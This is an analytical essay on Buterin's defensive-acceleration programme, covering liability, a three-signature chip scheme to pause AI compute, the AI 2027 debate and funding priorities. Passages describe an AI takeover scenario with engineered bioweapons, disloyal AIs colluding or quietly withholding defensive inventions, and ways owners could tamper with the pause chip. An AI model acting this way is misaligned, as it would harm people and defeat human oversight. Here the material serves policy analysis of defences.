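Liability gives firms the least incentive to prevent the largest harms. Suppose a firm worth $10 million has lax security that creates a 1 per cent chance of $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $100,000. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover the end of civilization, and no court would exist to enforce payment. Liability also works slowly, because firms learn what judges expect from years of cases. Buterin concedes that liability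 doesn't reach militaries.

### How the soft pause would work

Buterin would choose a soft pause if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular". This means having the ability ready to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

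Governments could start by registering AI hardware and verifying its location. Buterin also outlines a more advanced method, which relies on digital signatures:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The chip can recognize the signatures of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
2. Once a week, each body signs a message that permits AI hardware to run for that week. The message doesn't name any device or owner.
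3. Operators download the three signatures and pass them to their chips.
4. Each chip checks the signatures. If all three are valid, the hardware runs for another week, and if one is missing, it stops.

The scheme is all-or-nothing because the signatures are the same for every device. If the three bodies wanted to keep one army's data centre running, they would have to give it signatures that would work in every other data centre too. They might try to deliver the signatures secretly, so Buterin suggests that the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain. A legal order to shut down has no such safeguard, since a government can write in an exception.

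The system would place little burden on developers until someone uses it. He also hopes the weekly connection would be annoying enough to stop governments from extending the scheme to laptops. He expects a cut in computing power to matter under almost any future design of AI, especially early in a new approach, when quality depends heavily on computation. A 10- to 100-fold cut might decide a fast struggle between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it.

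Buterin calls both measures imperfect stopgaps. He reasons that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, and the scheme deliberately exempts laptops.

His five-year figure is a rule of thumb that fits some tasks better than others. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 processors, each 100 times as powerful as a laptop. A laptop could train an equal model in the same time five years later only if hardware and methods together became 25 times more efficient every year. Running a finished model takes far less computation, so a published or stolen model could reach laptops much sooner. The pause might therefore delay new systems for longer than five years, but it would do less to contain existing ones.

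### Whether the pause is feasible

The chip would go into new hardware, which makes timing a problem. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, all new hardware contains the chip from the start of 2027, and nobody retires old hardware. After one year, a pause could stop half of the world's AI computing power. That share would reach 90 per cent, the bottom of Buterin's range, after about 3.3 years and 99 per cent after 6.6 years. If superintelligence is three years away, the switch would arrive slightly too late unless governments also registered the older machines and shut them down by other means.

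Owners could also tamper with the chip, since the hardware is in their own buildings. Random inspections could find a large data centre, but a small change inside a processor is much harder to find. A country that makes its own processors could leave the chip out. The scheme therefore needs a treaty that includes every major manufacturer, and inspectors who can verify hardware. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, points out that the techniques for building trustworthy hardware would also help to verify such a treaty, so money spent on cyber defence would bring the pause closer.

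Requiring all three signatures also creates a weak point. One honest body can stop a dangerous AI by withholding its signature, but a body that fails or gives in to pressure can shut down everybody's AI in the same way. If each body has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 14 per cent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut the chance of an accidental shutdown to 0.7 per cent, but stopping a dangerous AI would then take two bodies. Hackers who wanted to disable the world's bug-finding and vaccine-designing systems would also know which three organizations to attack.

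### A global switch and the distrust of central power

Letting three bodies switch off most of the world's AI seems odd for a programme whose supporters distrust guardians. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist who wants many organizations to have powerful AI, considers concentrated power the greatest risk. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he warns that the proposed remedies for misuse themselves increase the risk of totalitarianism.

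The best argument for the soft pause is that its guardians would have very little power. They couldn't use the AI, see what it does or give anyone an advantage, and a shutdown would hit their own countries too. Buterin contrasts this arrangement with former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States wins a decisive lead and then more or less forces China to accept limits. Buterin wants any limits people have to accept to put them on an equal footing.

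However, a shutdown that applied equally to everyone would still affect some countries more than others. A country that relies little on AI could threaten to have a signature withheld to win concessions from one that relies on it heavily. Somebody would also have to choose the three bodies, and none of the guardians in Buterin's own polls attracted much trust. The soft pause is a limited exception to his principles, and it makes sense only if the danger is very large. Naam says he would reconsider his view if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is, rather than how much power anyone should have.

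### Buterin's response to the AI 2027 scenario

The fullest test of the three-route argument was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writer Scott Alexander and others published it in April 2025. In its darker ending, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and an AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

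Buterin expects AI to take longer than that, but he accepted the pace for the sake of argument and objected to the scenario's ending. It assumes that one AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the world has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put filters, lamps and sensors in our buildings.

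He estimated that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. Measles, among the most contagious diseases known, infects up to about 18 people per case where nobody is immune, so the three measures would bring that down to about one, just enough to stop its spread. The care-home trials have not demonstrated even a twofold cut from clean air, and with a cut of that size each case would still infect about two others.

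Buterin says defenders don't need a complete victory. An AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack that had a high chance of failing at least partly. This kind of deterrence works best on an AI that loses little by waiting. One that expected people to replace it next month might prefer a risky attack to none.

He also names three preconditions for his defences. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all of their systems at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. On hacking, he argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario supposes. On persuasion, he relies on loyal personal AI assistants, so that a superintelligent persuader would face people advised by a "slightly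 less" superintelligent AI. He thinks equipping politicians, officials and key company staff with these assistants would be enough at first.

### The replies from Kokotajlo and others

All of this depends on somebody having a second AI that is trustworthy and nearly as capable. Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in the scenario has one. OpenBrain and DeepCent each wrongly believe they have made their AI safe, and the leading companies absorb or ruin their rivals. The wonderful technologies of 2029 then come almost entirely from the systems that people need protection from. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, added that those systems could simply not invent any defence that stood in their way, or could produce a poor version of it.

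Kokotajlo thought even a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. He would feel more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might transform the economy, argued instead that a six-month lead may matter little in a physical conflict, because new factories and equipment take years to roll out.

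Davidson also suggested that OpenBrain's employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare its list with one from human experts. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would heed it. He said that OpenAI neglects reforms that would limit its own power, and the public doesn't treat this as proof of bad intentions because there is always another plausible explanation. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought it mattered more whether people could learn to check an AI's loyalty. AIs that were only somewhat superhuman might find it hard to hide a way to do this.

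Having several AIs wouldn't help if they joined forces. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that several disloyal systems might overthrow humanity together and share the gains. Davidson replied that people could offer a legally backed reward to one that informed on the rest. Finnveden favoured trying this but doubted that people would offer enough.

The exchange also revealed gaps in Buterin's list of three routes. Kokotajlo noted that an unhackable power grid wouldn't save France from robot armies built in the United States and China. Buterin includes police and anti-drone defence among his preconditions, but neither seems likely to stop an army. The list also omits a handover to AI that involves no attack, and none of the map's domains protects against one. If firms and ministries that let AI make their decisions do better than those that don't, people could gradually lose control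 without anyone having hacked, infected or deceived them.

Demski objected more broadly that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can list. That is a good reason not to rely on a list of three, but blocking the easy known routes is still worthwhile because it may at least delay an attack or make it visible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could cause human extinction, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. The experiment in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories suggests that such a tool is possible, so his question casts more doubt on whether defences will be deployed than on whether they can be built. Kokotajlo similarly challenged Buterin to provide an alternative scenario, running to about 2035, that showed who would build each defence,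 when, and why the leading AI would fail to stop them.

Kokotajlo and Buterin agreed on more than their argument suggests. Kokotajlo accepted that real events would be messier than his story, that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that it is a mistake to assume a single dominant AI is the only way forward. He also agreed that blanket hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right. Buterin would not speed up frontier AI just because it was open.

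They disagreed most clearly over Buterin's preference to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. Kokotajlo replied that societies catch murderers because they can't give everybody body armour. He thought the best strategy with superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful systems are trustworthy.

A year later, Kokotajlo's group had moved closer to Buterin's position on power. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), their new essay proposes to slow the arrival of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", with more transparency and with power spread across more companies and countries. The plan, called AI 2040, relies on a deal between the United States and China. *FP! Week In Review #41* compares that deal to the 2023 campaign for a pause, but is mainly sceptical of the plan's economics, which include average growth of 100 per cent a year through 2037.

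### The debate with Verdon

Guillaume Verdon approaches Buterin from the opposite side, as an accelerationist. Accelerationists see a plan for slowing AI as a fault in d/acc, not something it lacks. On 9 April 2026, a16z posted a debate between the two men, with Eddy Lazzarin asking the questions. a16z listed the subjects as whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, the risks of concentrated power, and who benefits from open source. Two months earlier, Buterin had described his position as "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration", in a post quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026).

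Accelerationists mainly argue that a pause would delay AI's benefits and that whatever enforces it would be dangerous. A rough calculation suggests that the first argument is the weaker. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented 5 per cent of those deaths, a year's pause would lead to three million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Buterin put the total risk at 8 or 9 per cent in 2024, so even a small reduction in that risk would be enough.

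The second argument still holds under this calculation. If the mechanism for enforcing a pause had a 1 per cent chance of helping to create a permanent tyranny, that could outweigh a small reduction in the risk of extinction. The details of the three signatures therefore matter a great deal to Buterin's case.

### What Buterin said in November 2026

News reports from November 2026 appear to contradict each other about whether Buterin still wants AI to slow down. On 3 November he gave a keynote at Devcon 8 in Mumbai. Faridi's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions* reports that he said AI was invalidating long-standing premises of computer security. The same day, Dobler's *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026) reported that he considers attempts to slow AI hopeless and fears that AI safety will come to mean dominance by a few. Six days later, Francis's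 *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026) reported that he backed a slower race to build data centres.

"Hopeless" is Dobler's summary in German, not a quotation. Both reports could be accurate, since a person can welcome slower growth in computing power while doubting that governments will ever agree to a halt. Buterin's own essay of July 2025 is firmer evidence than either headline, and that view would fit it. He wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in 30, but that how to slow it was "a challenging question". He thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was the least intrusive method.

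In October, Buterin praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced offensive cyber skills out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he said the world needed as much time as possible to review old code and formally verify new code. He considers it much less harmful to limit what a model can do than to limit who may use it, because restricting access could turn people into second- or third-class citizens based on their nationality and credentials.

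By the end of November Buterin was also arguing against a strategy called Plan C, as reported in EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*. Under Plan C, safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of less trusted ones, push for a worldwide halt and share the gains later. Buterin objected that this assumes these laboratories can make a powerful system safe and keep control of it while racing. If several laboratories followed the plan, each might see the others as the threat. He also noted that the leading laboratories' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries and contain nothing enforceable for the rest of the world.

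A Plan C halt and a soft pause would both stop AI development worldwide. Plan C would leave its organizers in the lead, but the soft pause's three-signature chip would stop them too. In November, Buterin proposed distributing defensive AI widely as an alternative. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would split a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, among several jurisdictions so that no single organization held the full set.

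If Dobler's summary is right, it leaves a gap in Buterin's 2025 reply, which offered the soft pause for the case in which defences would otherwise come too late. Without any way to slow AI development, the reply doesn't answer the original objection from people who expect superintelligence within a few years. Some slowing may be more achievable than it sounds, since it now has advocates inside the industry. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has published a second essay on pacing the frontier, with five elements that he wants in legislation.

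### How much time there may be

In July 2025 Buterin cited a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete on its own doubled about every seven months. He wrote that if the trend continued, AI would handle the equivalent of a whole human career by the mid-2030s.

The trend has since sped up. METR measures the length of these tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of that length since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, was at least 16 hours. A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, which is about 12.3 doublings from 16 hours.

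| Doubling time | When AI would reach a career-length task |
|---|---|
| 7 months | Spring 2033 |
| 4 months | Spring 2030 |
| 89 days | Spring 2029 |

Buterin's method therefore now gives dates several years earlier than his. But the table assumes exponential growth continues for twelve more doublings, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Succeeding at a test task half the time is also a low standard for replacing a person.

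Forecasts vary much more widely than these dates. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's target is not a neutral prediction. In July 2026, the forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Part of the difference comes from its demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

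If AGI arrives around 2050, Buterin's original programme has time to work, and the main danger of a pause is that someone will abuse it. If it arrives around 2030, software defences could still spread in time, but the chips needed for a soft pause would only just be reaching 90 per cent of computing power, even if manufacturers started in 2027. Preparing the means to pause early is therefore a small precaution worth taking for anyone who sees a serious chance of AGI by 2030.

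How far the best AI systems lead the others matters, as well as when they arrive. iProUP reports a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, scored 32.2 per cent on a test of offensive cyber skill. The leading closed American models averaged 76.2 per cent. For now, that gap keeps most criminals from carrying out powerful attacks, but defenders who rely on open models would be badly outmatched by a closed one that turned against them.

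### Joining human and machine minds

Defence and delay don't settle what people should do once superintelligence is possible. Buterin hopes that humans will eventually become part of it, an idea he says is far from original. He would begin with AI that is a tool rather than an independent agent. People would then use virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces to exchange information with AI faster and faster. Eventually, the superintelligence would be a tightly coupled combination of machines and people.

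Connecting human brains to AI is meant to avoid a choice between banning superintelligence forever and trusting a separate one to stay kind. But a human partner may slow the AI down. A company or army whose AI had to wait for a person's thoughts could lose to one whose AI didn't, so the plan needs the human contribution to remain valuable, or rules that stop people from removing it. Some readers of the 2023 essay also objected that connecting brains to AI is a strange way to start preserving human values, and would rather begin by protecting human lives as they are now.

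Merging with AI may also take too long. AI companies release new models every few months, while a brain implant needs years of trials before healthy people could reasonably accept one. Muscle sensors and headsets could arrive sooner, but they carry much less information. If superintelligence comes around 2030, hardly anyone will be ready to merge with it, so even this approach depends on someone finding a way to slow AI development.

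## Which technologies the essays put first

If advanced AI is only a few years away, people can't build everything on the map in time, so what they build first matters. In his two main essays and his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin often says which technologies deserve more effort. The interview's introduction lists the most valuable defensive technologies to accelerate as a topic, but in the conversation itself Wiblin asks only for examples of good work, and Buterin never ranks the categories.

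The table collects Buterin's clearest statements. Those from 2023 come from the founding essay, those from 2024 from the interview, and those from 2025 from his second essay.

| Item | His emphasis | Reason he gives | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient infrastructure | "most underrated defensive technology in the macro sphere" | Broken supply chains would cause most deaths in a nuclear war | 2023 |
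| Open-source defences against pandemics | "a medium amount of funding" could make them happen | Pandemics are becoming more likely, and good defences avoid compulsion | 2023 |
| Blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs | "could be necessary" | They provide security without central choke points or loss of privacy | 2023 |
| Wallet warnings | "we need much more of" this | People need help to understand what they sign and to avoid fraud | 2023 |
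| Defensive technology as a whole | "could be pressed 50 times harder than it is today" | It doesn't require people to trust a central authority | 2024 |
| Neglected measures against disease, such as clean air | "maybe at most $5 billion of government money" | They need no authoritarian measures, yet nobody is doing enough | 2024 |
| Computer security | Fixing it would "kneecap" a whole class of AI disasters | Those disasters depend on an AI hacking things | 2024 |
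| Tools for people to work with AI | "super important" | They give people more power and may lead towards merging with AI | 2024 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Some accelerationists should "work much more" on them | They could let humans become superintelligent | 2024 |
| Voting systems that limit the damage from fake accounts | "super valuable" | Checks on identity will always let some fakes through | 2024 |
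| Funding for public goods | "essential to a d/acc vision" | Avoiding central control rules out many business models | 2025 |
| Protection against airborne disease | "the most important form of transmission to guard against" | Recent research on how viruses spread | 2025 |
| Formal verification and secure hardware | "key to achieving d/acc goals" | They protect both cryptocurrency and society | 2025 |
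| Soft pause | "what I would go for" if liability were not enough | It would buy a year or two to prepare | 2025 |

Most of these phrases compare a technology with the attention it gets now. A technology can be underrated without being very important if people ignore it completely. A field that could use 50 times as much effort might still deserve less money than one that needs only twice as much.

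A few of the statements rank one option above another. Buterin considers resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile defence, and airborne disease more important to guard against than disease that spreads in other ways. He would also try liability before a soft pause. But each comparison stays within one domain or area of policy, so none helps a funder choose between, for example, clean air and secure software.

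Buterin also says very little about cost in these statements. He offers the $5 billion as a rough ceiling for "so many things" but doesn't list them, so it's unclear how much of it would pay for air filters. He gives no deadlines either. He thinks every room should have a filter or an ultraviolet lamp "at some point in the future". His plan for merging with AI is the nearest thing to a schedule, but its stages are "today", "tomorrow" and "over time".

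### Whether the 2023 essay assigns the work

Towards the end of the 2023 essay, Buterin addresses seven groups of readers: accelerationists, libertarians, pluralists, public health advocates, blockchain advocates, solarpunks and lunarpunks. Pluralists here follow the economist Glen Weyl in wanting better tools for cooperation between people who differ. Solarpunks imagine a green, communal future, while lunarpunks care most about privacy.

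Here Buterin tries to persuade each of the seven groups that d/acc suits what they already believe. He tells libertarians, for example, that d/acc is a more pragmatic version of their view, one that accepts some government intervention now to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later. He offers blockchain advocates a broader purpose than their old preoccupation with hyperinflation and banks. He doesn't give any group a task, though this would have been a natural place to divide up the work. Some groups can still guess which field to work in, since he mentions democratic coordination tools to the pluralists and privacy to the lunarpunks.

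He came closer to assigning work in the interview, when he suggested that accelerationists who look forward to humanity becoming superintelligent work on brain-computer interfaces. That advice matches the work to their motives, and it doesn't settle whether anyone should move from vaccine research to brain implants.

### What readers might infer

Buterin describes the bio defence pipeline in detail, and bio defence is the only domain for which he suggests a budget. These are reasonable grounds for concluding that it comes first, but the amount of detail may reflect what he happened to learn about. He told 80,000 Hours that he got into the subject by "a bit of an accident", after a windfall of cryptocurrency that he gave away partly for Covid relief.

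In his 2025 essay, Buterin describes three routes to an AI takeover and matches none of them with macro physical defence. Someone who worries mainly about AI might therefore put that domain last, even though he praises resilient infrastructure highly in the 2023 essay. He doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

His remarks about charity in the same interview suggest two more general rules, though he does not apply either to the map. He says that a problem affecting a billion people is about 1,000 times as important as one affecting a million. He also distinguishes work that can hardly do harm, such as giving out bed nets against malaria, from work that might turn out to be either good or bad overall. The rule about scale would favour whichever domain contains the largest threat, and the rule about harm would favour air filters over anything with military uses.

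His uncertainty about timing may explain why he doesn't rank the domains. He thinks AI could transform the world in five years, 50 or even 500, and sees value in doing some work for each possibility. Work that pays off in 50 years also gives people who want to delay AI a use for the extra time. This is a good argument for funding a mixture of work, but a funder still needs to know how much weight to give each possibility.

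### The charge that the map is unranked

Kevin Owocki, a co-founder of Gitcoin, makes the clearest complaint in *The d/acc Ecosystem* (2026). He accepts the philosophy but calls d/acc "a banner without an army". He says that nobody has comprehensively mapped the field, checked which projects really are defensive, or built a system to direct money to those with the most impact. He also asks how anyone would measure a reduction in harm.

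Other critics partly share this complaint. Nielsen found the 2023 list stimulating but remarked that it "could be made arbitrarily long". One early reader, in an online discussion, saw a seemingly random assortment of Buterin's beliefs and wondered how people could unite behind it. Neither explicitly asks for a ranking, but a list that anyone can extend indefinitely needs some way to choose from it.

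Owocki wants every item on the map to come with two sentences that explain which attack it defends against and how. He would then put three questions to each project:

- Will the product work, and can the team build it?
- If it succeeds, will it help defenders, and can it resist being turned to attack?
- Can it pay for itself, or will it always need donations?

These questions would rule out many bad projects, and the one about attack is especially useful because projects can so easily adopt the d/acc label. But a rooftop solar scheme and a hardened phone could both pass, and a funder would still have to choose between them. Owocki shares Buterin's philosophy but differs in emphasis. He calls detectors for AI-generated fakes legitimately defensive, because they turn AI against itself, and says that pervasive surveillance is only months away. He also values local energy and food production,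 but notes that they take a long time and don't suit venture investors. Buterin singled out that kind of infrastructure as the most underrated in its domain.

Owocki argues for an organization that would vet projects and coordinate funders, and he says nobody else is positioned to do it. His stake in the answer is a reason to be wary of his proposed solution, but the gap he describes is real.

### Why a coalition might not want a ranking

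The essays don't answer this charge directly, but they suggest two replies. The first is that a broad coalition doesn't need a single order of priorities. Buterin was delighted that people from very different fields took an interest in each other's work at the 2024 Devcon event, and wrote that this "alone shows the value of the idea". If he had announced that vaccines mattered ten times as much as voting tools, some of those people might not have come. In the interview, he made a similar point about the United Nations, saying that countries were willing to join partly because it tried to do so little.

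The coalition reply works better for specialists than for funders or students. A cryptographer can't quickly become a vaccine designer, so ranking bio defence higher may make little difference to her work. But a foundation can spend its next million dollars on either field, and a student choosing a degree has almost as much freedom. Both need some way to compare the domains, even if the coalition never officially adopts one.

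The other reply is that decentralized funders should choose for themselves. Buterin dislikes central planning because it gives control to elites who may abuse it, and because plans tend to fit present conditions too closely and then go out of date. An official list of priorities would look odd in a programme that opposes central control. But a published ranking doesn't have to bind anyone. Several organizations could publish competing rankings, and funders could see where the rankings differ and why.

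Buterin's own funding proposal, deep funding, does compare projects. He argues that people are bad at global questions, such as how valuable a project is to humanity. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Deep funding therefore asks jurors local questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to a particular outcome, and by how much. AI models compete to fill in the comparisons that the jurors don't make.

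If jurors give a sensor design 40 per cent of the credit for a successful air tester, and give some open-source software half of the credit for the sensor, the software gets 20 per cent of the credit for the tester. This seems a sensible way to reward obscure work that others rely on, but somebody must first decide how much the air tester matters compared with, say, a secure phone. The method also measures past contributions, which may be a poor guide to what more funding would achieve.

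### What a ranking needs

A small example shows what information a ranking requires. Suppose each of the four domains has one independent threat, with the chance of disaster given in the table. All the numbers are invented. The chance of escaping all four disasters is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 53.9 per cent. Now suppose each domain has one project that could halve that domain's chance of disaster, at the cost shown.

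| Domain | Chance of disaster | Chance of escaping all four if the project succeeds | Gain in percentage points | Cost | Gain per $1 billion | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio | 30% | 65.4% | 11.5 | $5 billion | 2.3 | 8 |
| Cyber | 10% | 56.9% | 3.0 | $1 billion | 3.0 | 2 |
| Info | 10% | 56.9% | 3.0 | $2 billion | 1.5 | 4 |
| Macro | 5% | 55.3% | 1.4 | $0.5 billion | 2.8 | 10 |

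Bio defence ranks first by total gain, because halving the largest threat helps far more than halving the smallest. By gain per dollar it ranks third, behind cyber and macro defence. The best choice also depends on the budget. A funder with $5 billion could raise the chance of escape to 65.4 per cent by spending it all on bio defence. Funding the other three projects instead would cost $3.5 billion and raise the chance to 61.6 per cent.

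The order changes again if the danger arrives in five years and any project unfinished by then is useless. Bio and macro defence drop out, and info defence, which was last by gain per dollar, moves up to second. The funder should then pay for the cyber and info projects, which together raise the chance of escape to 60.0 per cent. The assumption that unfinished projects are useless is too harsh for air filters, since each one protects a room as soon as someone switches it on. It fits vaccines better, because they protect nobody until they are ready.

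The calculation would change if all the danger came from one attacker who knew the odds and could choose among the four routes. The attacker would choose biology, with its 30 per cent chance of success, so work on the other domains would make no difference. Halving the biological threat would raise the chance of escape from 70 to 85 per cent. Halving it again, to 7.5 per cent, would raise the chance only to 90, because the attacker would switch to hacking or persuasion. Any further gain would then require reducing both of those threats. Real attackers probably fall between the two cases, since a skilled hacker can't necessarily build a virus.

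### Whether to spread the money anyway

Buterin generally prefers to combine approaches. He told 80,000 Hours that in charity, as in diet and exercise, he tries to "half-ass" every sensible philosophy at the same time, and he described his disposition as concave. If the benefits of spending on defensive technologies are also concave, each extra dollar spent on one technology does less good than the dollar before it, so it makes sense to spread money across several.

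Funders should not necessarily split their money evenly among the four domains. Suppose that spending a whole budget on any one domain would halve the threat there, and that the reduction grows with the square root of the spending, so a quarter of the money achieves half as much as all of it. An even split would then raise the chance of escaping all four threats to 63.8 per cent, while spending everything on bio defence would raise it to 65.4 per cent. A better division, with about 85 per cent for bio defence, 7 per cent each for cyber and info, and 1 per cent for macro, would raise it to 66.6 per cent. Even funders who prefer a mixture therefore need a rough idea of how large each threat is.

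The strongest case for Buterin's reticence is that nobody has reliable numbers to put into such a table. If the chance of a biological disaster were 10 per cent instead of 30, bio defence would fall from third to last by gain per dollar. Informed people disagree about risks by more than a factor of three. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, put it at 1 per cent. The effect of each project is just as uncertain. The trials of air cleaning in care homes haven't shown that it halves infections.

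Funders rely on guesses about priorities even when they don't write them down. Giving equal grants to all four domains also relies on a guess, and nobody can correct it if it stays hidden. An explicit ranking might be badly wrong and still be useful, because readers could see which trial or forecast could change the order.

### Roadmaps that explain their choices

Other programmes have gone further towards ranking technologies. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought consider which uses of AI to speed up, looking for tools that would help people understand the world, coordinate, or deal with particular threats to humanity's survival. They assume many such tools will arrive eventually, so they ask whether extra work now would bring a tool forward enough to matter. That criterion would count against a d/acc project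 that companies are about to build anyway, however defensive it is.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, takes a more practical approach in *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of proposals for AI projects in science and security. One proposal, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate old open-source software into a programming language that prevents many common security flaws. It would cover about 100 million lines of code by 2030 and cost about $100 million. The collection doesn't rank all its projects, but readers can compare their costs and later check whether they met their targets.

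Buterin's essays cover a much wider range of technologies than either roadmap, and he is trying to win people over to a general direction, so a complete ranking of everything from vaccines to voting tools would probably be false precision. But for the pandemic pipeline, he already has a rough budget of $5 billion and a target of one month from outbreak to vaccine. He could say how he would divide the money between air cleaning, early detection and vaccines, and which results would make him change the split.

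## The money and communities behind d/acc

Buterin was funding pandemic defences well before he named d/acc, with money that came from a publicity stunt. In early 2021, the anonymous creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency named after a dog breed, sent him half of all the coins. He destroyed most of them, worth more than $6 billion on paper, according to The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*.

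In May 2021 he sent another 50 trillion coins to CryptoRelief, a fund that Sandeep Nailwal, co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, had started the month before to help India through its second wave of Covid. CoinDesk's *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects Worldwide* (2022) values them at about $1.2 billion at the time. Nobody could have sold them for that much, because a large sale drives down the price of a thinly traded coin. The news alone cut the price of two other joke coins he gave away, Akita Inu by 44 per cent and Dogelon Mars by 57 per cent, Fortune (2021) reported, and some holders were furious with him. CryptoRelief reportedly raised a little over $400 million from its sales, about a third of the $1.2 billion, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin $100 mln Shiba Inu fund backs anti-COVID efforts*.

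Another batch of coins, worth about $665 million on paper, went to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The gift doesn't count as d/acc money because it came before d/acc and was not meant for building defensive technology, though it is far larger than everything that does count.

In January 2022 CryptoRelief returned $100 million to Buterin in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Nailwal explained that Buterin, "a non-Indian", could quickly put the money into high-risk, high-reward projects. In an announcement reproduced in *Vitalik creates USD100m org to fund covid science and relief*, Buterin said he had co-founded an organization called Balvi to spend the money with help from scientific advisers. He listed vaccine research, air filtration, ventilation and testing as likely subjects, and gave a blockchain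 address where anyone could track the money.

CryptoRelief granted Buterin another $90 million the following year, bringing the total to $190 million, according to Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*. Buterin said that projects funded by the second grant would have to open-source as much of their research as was viable, a condition close to d/acc's central ideas. The word "viable" is open to interpretation, since a company that needs investors can argue that publishing everything would ruin it.

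### What Balvi and Kanro paid for

The table lists the grants whose recipient and amount are public. Kanro is a second fund that Buterin set up to support open-source science.

| Recipient | Fund | Amount | Purpose | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBio Research Foundation | Balvi | $15 million | Long Covid research | News report and a partner charity |
| PolyBio Research Foundation | Kanro | $15 million | Further Long Covid research and clinical trials | Recipient |
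| University of California San Diego | Balvi | $15 million | How microbes survive and travel in air | Recipient |
| University of Maryland | Balvi | $9.4 million | Germicidal ultraviolet light | Recipient |
| University of New South Wales | Balvi | $5.3 million | Early detection of outbreaks | News report |
| Patient-Led Research Collaborative | Balvi | $3 million | Long Covid research | Recipient |
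| RaDVaC | Balvi | $2.5 million | Open-source vaccines | News report on Buterin's post |

The seven grants total $65.2 million, about a third of what CryptoRelief sent to Buterin. The source for the outbreak grant is Philanthropic People's *Vitalik Buterin puts money against disease* (2023), which also lists the Maryland grant as $9 million rather than the university's figure of $9.4 million. Benzinga (2022) reports the RaDVaC figure and mentions an ultraviolet light project in the same round.

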